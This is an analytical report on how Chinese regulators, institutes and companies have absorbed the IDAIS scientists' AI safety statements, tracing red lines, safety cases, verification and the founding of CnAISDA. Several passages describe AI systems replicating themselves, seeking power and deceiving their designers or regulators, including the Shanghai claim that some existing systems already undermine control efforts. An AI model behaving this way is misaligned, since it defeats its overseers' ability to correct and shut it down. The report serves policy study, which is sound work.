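# How Chinese government bodies, institutes and companies have taken up international scientists' statements on AI safety

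## Who makes AI policy in China, and what it said about AI risk before 2023

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior computer scientists from China and other countries to discuss how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and to sign a joint statement. The first meeting was held in Oxford in October 2023, followed by meetings in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Since the first meeting, Chinese officials, state institutes and companies have written more and more about some of the same dangers, above all loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

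It is hard to judge from outside whether Chinese government bodies, institutes and companies took up these ideas because of the scientists. One reason is that Chinese officials were writing about "controllable" AI years before the scientists first met. Readers therefore need to know who writes Chinese AI policy, how much force each kind of document has, and which phrases were already in use by October 2023.

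### The bodies that write the rules

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the State Council, the country's cabinet, rank above China's ministries. The party leadership sets priorities in speeches and Central Committee decisions, and the State Council turns them into national plans and divides the work among ministries. In its 2017 national AI plan, for example, the State Council gave the Ministry of Science and Technology an office to carry out the plan and ordered the creation of an expert committee to advise on strategy.

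Such committees matter more than readers used to American politics might expect. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Matt Sheehan (2024) writes that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and that Chinese business leaders have less appetite for public policy debates, and less ability to shape them, than American ones.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct power over AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes it as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, and it is also the main office for online censorship. Companies must pass a CAC review before offering a generative AI product to the public. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) infer that if the authorities ever blocked a model on safety grounds, CAC would probably be the one to do it. But CAC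 does not control AI policy alone. A specialist told the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, in an interview published after the party's 2024 plenum, that the leadership no longer saw AI governance mainly as a matter of managing public opinion, which it could leave to CAC, but as a question of national power.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) treats AI as an industry to build. Its action plan for 2018 to 2020, translated by DigiChina, includes concrete metrics for progress. MIIT also houses the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that has tested AI systems since 2018 and manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings together companies and universities. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, has a smaller role in AI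 risk, though it issued the 2023 rules on generative AI jointly with CAC, MIIT and four other bodies.

Technical standards come from TC260, a committee that belongs to the national standards body and works under CAC. Companies help write its documents. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI, lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group among its drafters, along with two state-owned banks and several government testing centres. So when a company's practice matches a TC260 text, the company may have helped write it.

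### Which documents bind a company

The table lists kinds of documents roughly from most to least authoritative, because a statement about loss of control carries more authority in a regulation than in a pledge.

| Kind of document | Example | Does it bind a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Decision of the CCP's Third Plenum, July 2024 | Not directly; it tells officials what to build |
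| Law | Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | Yes |
| Departmental regulation | Rules on generative AI services, July 2023 | Yes |
| Mandatory national standard | Standard on labelling AI-generated content, 2025 | Yes |
| Recommended national standard | Basic security requirements for generative AI services, 2025 | Not on paper; largely yes in practice, through CAC's review |
| Guidance framework | AI Safety Governance Framework, first edition 2024 | No |
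| Industry pledge | AI safety commitments, December 2024 | No |

The party decision is unusual because it sets no rule that a company could break. It came from the Third Plenum, a meeting that the leadership holds about once every five years to set economic and social policy, and it called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Ministries have to act on it, and any official who wants to write a rule can cite it as support.

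Chinese law obliges companies to meet mandatory standards and only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. But according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a developer must file a model with CAC before launching it, and the model must meet CAC's standards to pass. This makes nominally voluntary standards close to mandatory in practice.

Drafters can also drop wording as a text gains authority. In February 2024 TC260 issued technical guidance on testing generative AI which, according to Elmgren and Guest, encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as AI systems that deceive people or improve themselves. It prescribed no tests for them. TC260 then began to turn the guidance into a national standard. Its May 2024 draft left out the long-term risks but kept the content checks.

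### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and context does not always show which is meant. The translators of TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019) describe its subject as "AI security and AI safety" standards, using both English words for *anquan*. A 2021 paper on how a superhuman AI might escape its makers has "Security Risks" in its English title, where an English-speaking researcher would almost certainly have written "safety".

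In AI policy the word covers at least three concerns, of which control of content is the oldest and best enforced. The 2025 standard on generative AI lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. China Media Project examined a set of sample questions, produced partly by a body central to drafting the standard, that treats Taiwan's democratization as a threat to national unity. When it asked a model from Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, about Taiwan's democratization, the model answered that no such process existed.

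*Anquan* can also mean cybersecurity, as in protecting a model or its data from attack, or safety from dangerous capabilities and loss of control, which is what researchers abroad usually mean by AI safety. The same document often covers several of these meanings. CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, checks models for gender bias, violent content, offences against "public order and morality" and, it seems, "appeals for rights" in a model's answers. Elmgren and Guest cautiously interpret the last item as a possible sign of concern about loss of control.

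The surrounding text is usually the best guide to what *anquan* means. The Third Plenum decision puts its clause on AI *anquan* in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and deals with generated content in another section. Sheehan concludes from this that the clause concerns large-scale threats to the public, not content, which seems right. It is less clear which threats the leadership had in mind, since the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations.

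Specialists disagree about what "safety" means in texts that give little context. Carnegie's Scott Singer took the December 2024 industry pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers think alike about catastrophic risk. China Media Project replied that ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to the content-heavy standard, so the pledge probably meant the party's kind of safety. The overlap shows that the companies knew the political meaning well, but not that they intended only that meaning, since a company that has to satisfy CAC would have helped with the standard whatever it thought about rogue AI.

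### What officials had written by October 2023

The phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" appears in the State Council's 2017 plan, six years before the first IDAIS statement. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan also contains a passage on an "AI security supervision and evaluation system", with early warning, risk assessment, testing methods and a platform for certifying AI products. A reader who first saw these items in a 2025 document could easily mistake them for ideas borrowed from abroad.

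The *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) listed disruption to jobs, law, privacy and international relations as dangers of AI. It called for attention to employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It came closest to discussing loss of control in a single mention of "robot alienation", as a common international problem that China should help to study. The legal database China Justice Observer classes the plan as "government policy", and most of its text is about catching up with and then overtaking other countries.

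Sheehan argues that when CCP leaders used the word "controllable" over the years, the context pointed to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, and had little to do with whether operators could control a system. A country that uses domestic chips and software can have fully "controllable" AI in this sense and still build a model that nobody can switch off.

The meaning began to widen through people who were later involved with the statements. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who heads a security centre at Tsinghua, led work on a set of AI principles. These included the idea that AI should be safe (or secure) and controllable, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Fu herself credits the state, and when asked at the 2025 Paris AI summit how the Chinese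 view AI risk, she pointed to the 2017 plan (Tsinghua CISS, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit*). She was speaking to a foreign audience and had reason to show that China had started early, but the plan's wording supports her account.

The clearest precedent is *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), which an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued that September. The Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan chaired the committee. The document's article on controllability is about whether people can stop an AI system, no longer about who owns the technology. It gives people the right to refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from it or terminate the system's operation at any time. It also includes the sentence "Ensure that AI is always under human control."

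The norms' American translators note that the committee neither explained how anyone would enforce them nor mentioned any punishment. Sheehan treats them as soft law from one ministry, not necessarily representing the views of the party leadership. Another advisory text from 2021, the guidelines on ethical risks that TC260 issued in January, was milder still. According to a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the guidelines address harm to social values, individual rights and fairness, and the blurring of responsibility.

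Chinese scientists had meanwhile gone much further than the officials. The 2021 paper with "Security Risks" in its title was co-written by Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory and has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. He and his coauthors described an AI that improves itself repeatedly until it far exceeds human intelligence, and wrote that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Yao began raising safety in public talks around 2020. Scientists with access to the leadership were making the argument at home, in Chinese, before IDAIS gave them an international platform.

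Little of this reached the binding rules. CAC's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, from 2021 and 2022, required providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations, but these were meant to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and content that infringed people's economic or social rights. The 2023 rules on generative AI kept that focus. The main change from the draft to the final version, issued in July 2023, was looser control. Singer and colleagues link the new call for equal emphasis on development and safety to the party's wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

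That same month a Chinese official spoke plainly about loss of control. On 18 July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that governments must prevent AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse", ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", and keep humanity able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by the American research institute MIRI. The memo is selective because it collects encouraging statements, but Zhang was speaking for his government, three months before the Oxford meeting. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned the council at the same session that AI could cause human extinction.

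In October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS statement, Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for keeping AI under human control. That wording was already two years old, so later documents that only repeat it, or that ask for AI to be "controllable", are not evidence that the joint statements had an effect. A requirement that developers test their models for a named dangerous ability would be better evidence, because the evaluations required by binding rules before the Oxford meeting focused on content.

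## What the joint statements asked governments and developers to do

At Oxford and four later meetings, the scientists made requests that went well beyond what Chinese officials had already written about human control. Some are specific enough to check, such as a way to shut down every copy of a dangerous model or a fixed share of research budgets for safety.

The joint statements addressed their requests to governments in general and to the leading AI countries in particular. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, now organises the IDAIS meetings with local partners. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no funding from corporate AI labs.

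### One sentence in May 2023, a list of measures in October

In May 2023, five months before the Oxford meeting, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who led Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The statement proposes no specific measures, so nobody could check whether a government had carried it out. It shows that prominent Chinese scientists were willing to sign a warning about extinction before IDAIS existed.

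The Oxford participants proposed specific measures. Zhang and Yao convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Tsinghua AIR dates it to 18–20 October 2023 and counts more than 20 participants, only some of whom signed. Russell's research centre, CHAI, hosted it at Ditchley Park near Oxford with the non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation. They released the statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, four of whom worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, and Zhang HongJiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute.

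The scientists wanted governments to require registration for the creation, sale or use of any model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. This would cover a powerful model that a company kept for its own staff. China already required companies to file with the CAC, but only for services offered to the public, and regardless of how capable the model was.

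They also asked governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and require independent audits of developers' information security and model safety. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments, their risk management policies, and their predictions of how a system would behave in outside tests and after release. Asking a company for predictions is unusual but useful, because a regulator can later check whether the company understood its own system.

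The Oxford signatories asked for red lines but did not yet name any. They wanted any system that crossed one to be terminated immediately, along with all its copies, and governments to cooperate to keep the ability to do this. Developers of the most advanced models would have to show, both during training and before release, that their systems would stay within the lines. The scientists also asked leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

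CHAI published the statement in English and Chinese, and the Chinese version contains a stronger warning and a stricter proposal. The English version warns that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese version uses 将 ("will") instead of "may". In the English version, developers "should" satisfy regulators that a system will not cross the red lines. In the Chinese version, they "must" (必须) do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which comes close to a licensing system.

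### Five red lines in Beijing

The scientists met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with BAAI as co-host. Thirteen of the signatories worked in China. Besides the four from the Oxford meeting, they included Fu Ying, Xue Lan, BAAI's chairman Huang Tiejun, its director Wang Zhongyuan, and Yang Yaodong, who runs an alignment lab at Peking University. Four more came from business: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and the investor Tian Suning.

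This time they named the red lines. The table shortens the definitions in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", whether by making exact copies or by creating new systems of similar or greater ability |
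| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
| Cyberattacks | Autonomously carry out cyberattacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | Consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines |

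Testers can check for the abilities prohibited by the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception before a system is released. But the line on power seeking prohibits actions, so a regulator might learn of a breach only after it had happened, and would then have to decide how much power is "undue". The scientists also set no numbers for "substantially" or "serious". They acknowledged the gap and called for methods to make the lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them.

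The wording on replication requires human assistance as well as human approval. On a literal reading, an AI system would cross the line if a company told it to build a better successor and then left it to work unaided, because the company would have approved the improvement without assisting in it.

The scientists said developers should have to "convincingly demonstrate", through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. They repeated the Oxford request for registration and extended it to training runs, with computing power as an alternative threshold. Governments could then learn about a model during training, before anyone knows exactly what it will be able to do. The scientists also wanted countries to make access to their markets depend on whether an international audit found that the seller's home country met global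 standards. As at Oxford, they asked both developers and government funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety.

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the meeting's press release, says the officials expressed "enthusiasm" about the statement. It names none of them, and the organisers had an interest in reporting a favourable response. Still, the proposal reached some people in government within a day of its completion.

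Two months later, several of the same people made their case in *Science*. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the one-third figure for large technology companies and public funders. Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and the political scientist Gao Qiqi were among the 25 authors. The paper also made requests that the Beijing signatories had not, including that whistleblowers be protected and that governments be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. A Chinese research institute could cite an article in a leading journal more easily than a conference statement, and later echoes of the scientists' ideas may come from this paper.

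### Venice and the question of proof

By September 2024 the scientists had turned to how to verify that developers and countries were respecting the red lines. The Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, hosted them in Venice from 5 to 8 September. IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) announced their statement on 16 September. Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, Zhang HongJiang, Wang and Yang Yaodong signed again. The new Chinese signatories were Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist; He Tianxing of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads; and Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. IDAIS also marks Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory in its biographical notes, though its list under the statement omits him.

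IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked each state to develop authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its territory. These authorities would together draw up a global contingency plan. An international body would ensure that every state adopted minimum preparations: model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires". The statement also asked states to adequately fund the AI safety institutes that several governments had set up after the British and Korean summits. China had no such institute when the participants met.

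Their most detailed request concerns the *safety case*, an engineering term for an argument, with evidence, that a design is safe. The builder of a nuclear plant, for example, has to present one as well as pass inspections. The Venice signatories wanted frontier developers to present one too, with a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. They argued that tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, and that failing to find a dangerous ability is poor proof that the model lacks it.

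Only models above early-warning thresholds would need a safety case. Governments would set these thresholds at levels of capability where a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below them would go through limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit the safety case before deployment, and a state could require independent experts to approve it before further training as well. Third parties with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would audit the claims. The developer would keep monitoring the model after release, and the model would shut down safely if it ran outside the conditions its safety case assumed. The scientists also suggested that AI engineers should owe the public a personal duty like that of doctors or lawyers.

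A government that received such a safety case would still have to decide whether to believe it, and a foreign government would have more reason for doubt. So the scientists asked states, philanthropists and companies to set up funds for research into verification, covering independent audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. This research might eventually let one state check another's claims about its large training runs without seeing the model. The Venice text drops the one-third figure and says the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development, a vaguer target that nobody could hold a particular government or company to.

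The signatories also asked states to cooperate on AI safety even as they compete over AI capabilities. China could agree to this in a speech without giving anything up. Accepting verification would be much harder politically, because China would have to let outsiders check its compliance.

### Deception in Shanghai

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It focused on AI deception, particularly systems that mislead the people who are supposed to control them.

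At earlier meetings the scientists had mostly described loss of control as a future danger. In Shanghai they wrote that some existing systems were already able to undermine their makers' attempts to keep them safe and under control, and showed a tendency to do so. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identifies this shift from future to present as the main novelty and finds much of the rest familiar. Concordia is a Beijing-based AI safety organisation whose chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement, so it had no motive to play down what was new.

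The participants asked governments to require safety assurance from developers, in the form of rigorous evaluations, attempts by testers to provoke dangerous behaviour, and monitoring before and after release. They also asked the international community to agree on "global verifiable red lines" for AI behaviour, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. This combined the red lines from the Beijing statement with the verification from the Venice statement, which made sense because a government could otherwise accept a red line in public and ignore it. Finally, they called for research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safety afterwards.

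The list of signatories may matter more than the text. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu and Xue signed again, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the developer Stepfun, joined them. According to IDAIS, Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, also signed. Wei directs CAICT's AI institute and chairs a working group of the industry alliance AIIA, and Hu leads a group on AI governance in the same alliance.

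CAICT is part of the system that produces Chinese AI policy, so Wei and Hu's signatures make it easier to believe that the statement reached that system. The signatures also make the statement's influence harder to trace, because people who write pledges for Chinese companies were now helping to write the scientists' requests. CAICT had been promoting a set of company safety commitments since December 2024, seven months before Wei and Hu signed, so any resemblance between those commitments and the Shanghai text could have come from CAICT.

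### Attackers with AI: London, April 2026

The fifth meeting focused on people who would use AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and gave much less attention to loss of control. The Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted it at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua's notices of 27 May and 3 June name Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) is the English notice. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full statement in Chinese and English.

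The signatories predicted that within a year, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They thought some damage was already likely. They expected the same to happen more slowly in biology. The Chinese footnote defines non-state actors as those without government authorisation, which excludes hackers working for a state. This exclusion probably made the text easier to sign for people from countries that accuse each other of hacking. The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

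On cyberattacks they asked governments to:

- protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids
- build up their own capacity to evaluate what frontier models can do in an attack
- agree with developers on capability thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay

The scientists wanted the thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They were most concerned about open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and the developer cannot take them back. This bears directly on China, where several leading developers publish their weights. The scientists also asked developers to give trusted defenders early access to the strongest models, so that the defenders could fix vulnerabilities before attackers found them, and to verify the identity of other users.

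For biology, the scientists asked developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models, which they considered an imperfect measure but one of the few available. They asked governments to test whether a model gives real help to experts and non-experts who want to cause harm, under a tiered system of oversight like the safety levels of biological laboratories. Their most concrete request was for governments to coordinate on mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis, so that companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is ordering part of a pathogen.

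These requests are a retreat from the Beijing red lines. In 2024 the scientists wanted no AI system to be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously. In 2026 they wrote that some frontier systems could already execute operations that had once taken specialists weeks, and they asked for limits on who may use those systems. A government that restricted access to a powerful hacking model would be doing what the London signatories asked, even though the Beijing signatories may have wanted to rule out such a model.

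The London requests are also weaker evidence of influence, since the Chinese government has its own reasons to protect power grids from hackers and might write rules on that subject without the scientists' urging. A rule on AI systems that deceive their testers would be harder to explain without the scientists' influence.

### Larger documents that ask for less

Chinese experts have also contributed to two broader international documents. One is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by Bengio. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers to its 2025 edition. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) describes the next edition as the work of more than 100 independent experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes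 that policy recommendations are outside the report's scope. A ministry can use the report to judge how strong the evidence for a risk is, but it has to decide for itself what to do.

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that grew out of an April 2025 meeting, which Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin helped to plan. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates the list after a second meeting in May 2026, with more attention to autonomous AI agents and misuse. Its organisers want governments and companies to invest more in safety research, but they set no amount and propose no regulation.

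A Chinese ministry could endorse both documents in full without changing any rules. They still matter as alternative sources, because a Chinese text that mentions biological misuse, for example, may draw on the International AI Safety Report and not on IDAIS.

### A checklist of requests

The list below restates the main IDAIS requests as claims about China that a reader can mark true or false. It omits requests too vague to check, such as the call for systems that are safe by design. If an item contains the word "requires", a guidance framework or industry pledge does not satisfy it, even if the wording is close.

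1. Oxford and Beijing: the government requires developers to register models and training runs above a set threshold of capability or computing power, including open-source copies and derivatives.
2. Oxford and Venice: the government requires independent third parties to audit frontier developers, including before deployment.
3. Oxford, Beijing and Venice: the government requires frontier developers to demonstrate to a regulator, before deployment, that a system will not cross the five red lines.
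4. Oxford: the government can terminate a system that crosses a red line, including all its copies, and has a rapid and safe procedure for doing so.
5. Venice: the government has set early-warning thresholds and requires a safety case for any model that exceeds them.
6. Venice: a Chinese authority has the task of detecting and responding to AI incidents and catastrophic risks, and has a contingency plan for severe ones.
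7. Oxford and Beijing: Chinese developers and government funders spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.
8. Beijing, Venice and Shanghai: China has joined an international agreement on red lines that includes a means of verifying compliance.
9. London: a Chinese public body evaluates frontier models for cyberattack capabilities and for the help they give to biological misuse.
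10. London: Chinese law requires testing before release, and a delay where warranted, for models above a set threshold of cyber capability, including open-weight models.
11. London: Chinese law requires companies that synthesise nucleic acids to screen their orders.

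## The Chinese signatories and the association they founded

Governments would have to carry out most of the requests on that list. Some of the Chinese signatories sit on official committees, and others can get a meeting with a senior official. In February 2025 several of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight institutions. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes (AISIs) through which other governments study or test advanced AI.

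### Five signatories and their ties to the state

Andrew Yao has the most prestige. Xi Jinping praised his scientific work in a public letter in 2024, and Yao runs both the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the newer College of AI at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues, who wrote the fullest history of CnAISDA, list no government advisory committee seat for him, so his influence seems to rest on his reputation. He has spoken bluntly in China about AI risk. At the 2024 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, an annual event with strong government backing, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In June 2025, a month before the IDAIS meeting on deception, he warned of "existential risks" once large models begin to deceive, according to a newspaper report that MIRI cites.

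Xue Lan has the best documented ties to the government. He is an outside adviser to the State Council and chaired the ministry committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms. His Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) at Tsinghua has made recommendations on domestic AI rules. He signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements.

Xue's role also makes it harder to tell who influenced whom. Singer and colleagues name him as lead drafter of a paper describing AI safety as a global public good, which several Chinese institutions published in July 2024. Two months later, the scientists in Venice used the same phrase in the title of their statement, and Xue may well have introduced it there. A later Chinese document that calls AI safety a public good could therefore be drawing on his paper rather than the Venice statement.

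Zeng Yi sits on the national committee that Xue chaired and was a member of the United Nations' high-level advisory body on AI. He directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, which does the work of a safety institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models. Zeng signed the first three IDAIS statements, but IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* does not list him among the Shanghai signatories.

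IDAIS lists Fu Ying as a signatory of the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, but not the Oxford one. She publicly announced CnAISDA in Paris in February 2025, but the association's website did not name her when Singer and colleagues published their profile of her that June. The profile mentions none of her signatures. By October, the same three authors were describing her as the association's primary public spokesperson in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). Her link to the state is her career as a diplomat. Her centre at Tsinghua has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security.

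Zhang Ya-Qin has the weakest documented link. His known positions are in business and academia, including foreign membership of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He is not among the seven people Elmgren and colleagues name as leaders of CnAISDA.

The signatories with formal government roles are not the ones who have signed most consistently. Yao and Zhang signed again in London in 2026. Xue and Fu also work at Tsinghua, but the university's notices about that meeting do not mention them, which suggests that neither signed.

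### How academics reach Chinese leaders

According to Singer and colleagues, policy ideas often reach the Chinese government mainly through academics, who bring technical knowledge and news of what other countries are doing. Some academics advise senior party leaders directly. Committees like the one Xue chaired are the regular channel. Experts also brief Politburo members at study sessions.

The expert at the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Zheng had signed none of the IDAIS statements, and Concordia AI notes that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Three months after the session, at WAIC, he warned that AI systems in charge of their own training could exceed "the boundaries of human forecasts and control". It is not publicly known whether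 he told the Politburo the same thing, but if he did, the leadership heard about loss of control from someone with no known connection to the dialogues.

The dialogues have also given foreign scientists direct access to officials. After the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the participants presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives, as they had in Beijing the year before. Around the same time, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, the Canadian Turing Award winner, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. According to the official account, Chen said that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety". The account mentions no specific risks, though Concordia thinks Hinton probably raised the ones he had been discussing in public, such as loss of control.

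This kind of access comes with constraints. University presidents in China are generally party officials, so research priorities stay close to national ones. A professor who advises the State Council can safely warn that AI may escape human control, because Chinese officials have said the same, but he would probably find it much harder to press for the verification that the Venice statement proposed.

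### From a panel in Beijing to a side event in Paris

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute (AISI) arose because governments had begun to cooperate through such institutes and China did not have one. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023 at the British summit at Bletchley Park. China sent a delegation of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, and signed the summit's declaration. But DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that China was not among the countries that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to build a network of AISIs. When the network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members, a few Chinese experts joined some of the meetings but China had no seat.

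Outsiders could only guess at the reason. Perhaps the Chinese bureaucracy was slow, or the organisers wanted only like-minded partners. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

In June 2024 BAAI, which had co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in March, held its annual conference. On a safety panel there, several Chinese panellists spoke enthusiastically about a possible Chinese AI safety institute in response to remarks by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had signed the Oxford statement. Singer and colleagues found no earlier sign that China might create one. When the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight in July, some people took this as evidence that the leadership might support the idea.

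Several groups then tried to become the official institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. A group in Shanghai launched in July, and Zeng's Beijing-AISI launched in September. Websites also appeared that claimed to represent a national body. One used the Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted, with a different English translation, and named no people or organisations. The Internet Archive first captured it that September.

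Also in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to an AISI. According to IDAIS, he and his fellow signatories in Venice asked states that same month to encourage AI safety institutes. Their request may have strengthened the case for a Chinese institute, but the discussion in China had begun three months earlier.

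Then nothing official happened for months. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, written during this period, still considered it plausible that China would name a single counterpart. Meanwhile, in January 2025, France and India announced their own AI safety institutes, both networks of existing organisations, as Canada's already was. Neither announcement mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

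By 6 February 2025 DigiChina had found a CnAISDA website and an entry for the association among the official side events of the Paris AI Action Summit. Fu told an audience in Paris on 10 February that China had set up its counterpart with government support, and the launch event followed on 11 February. Some sources misdate the launch. The April 2026 version of the MIRI memo gives the correct month, but a later version gives June 2025, when Singer and colleagues published their study.

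Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue's I-AIIG organised the event. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports more than 60 experts at the event and names Yao, Xue, Tegmark and Tang Jie, a Venice signatory, among the speakers. Tegmark argued that powerful AI systems should have to pass safety standards before release, as medicines do, while an MIIT laboratory director talked about what AI could do for farming, business, shoppers and doctors. Yao said that scientists around the world had reached a consensus on safety.

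Xue, who chaired, said the association brought together Chinese expertise to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. He would have had good reason to say this whether or not it was true, because in China an organisation gains legitimacy by carrying out a leader's programme. Still, the founders' own account is that the association comes from a state initiative, and that account does not include the IDAIS statements.

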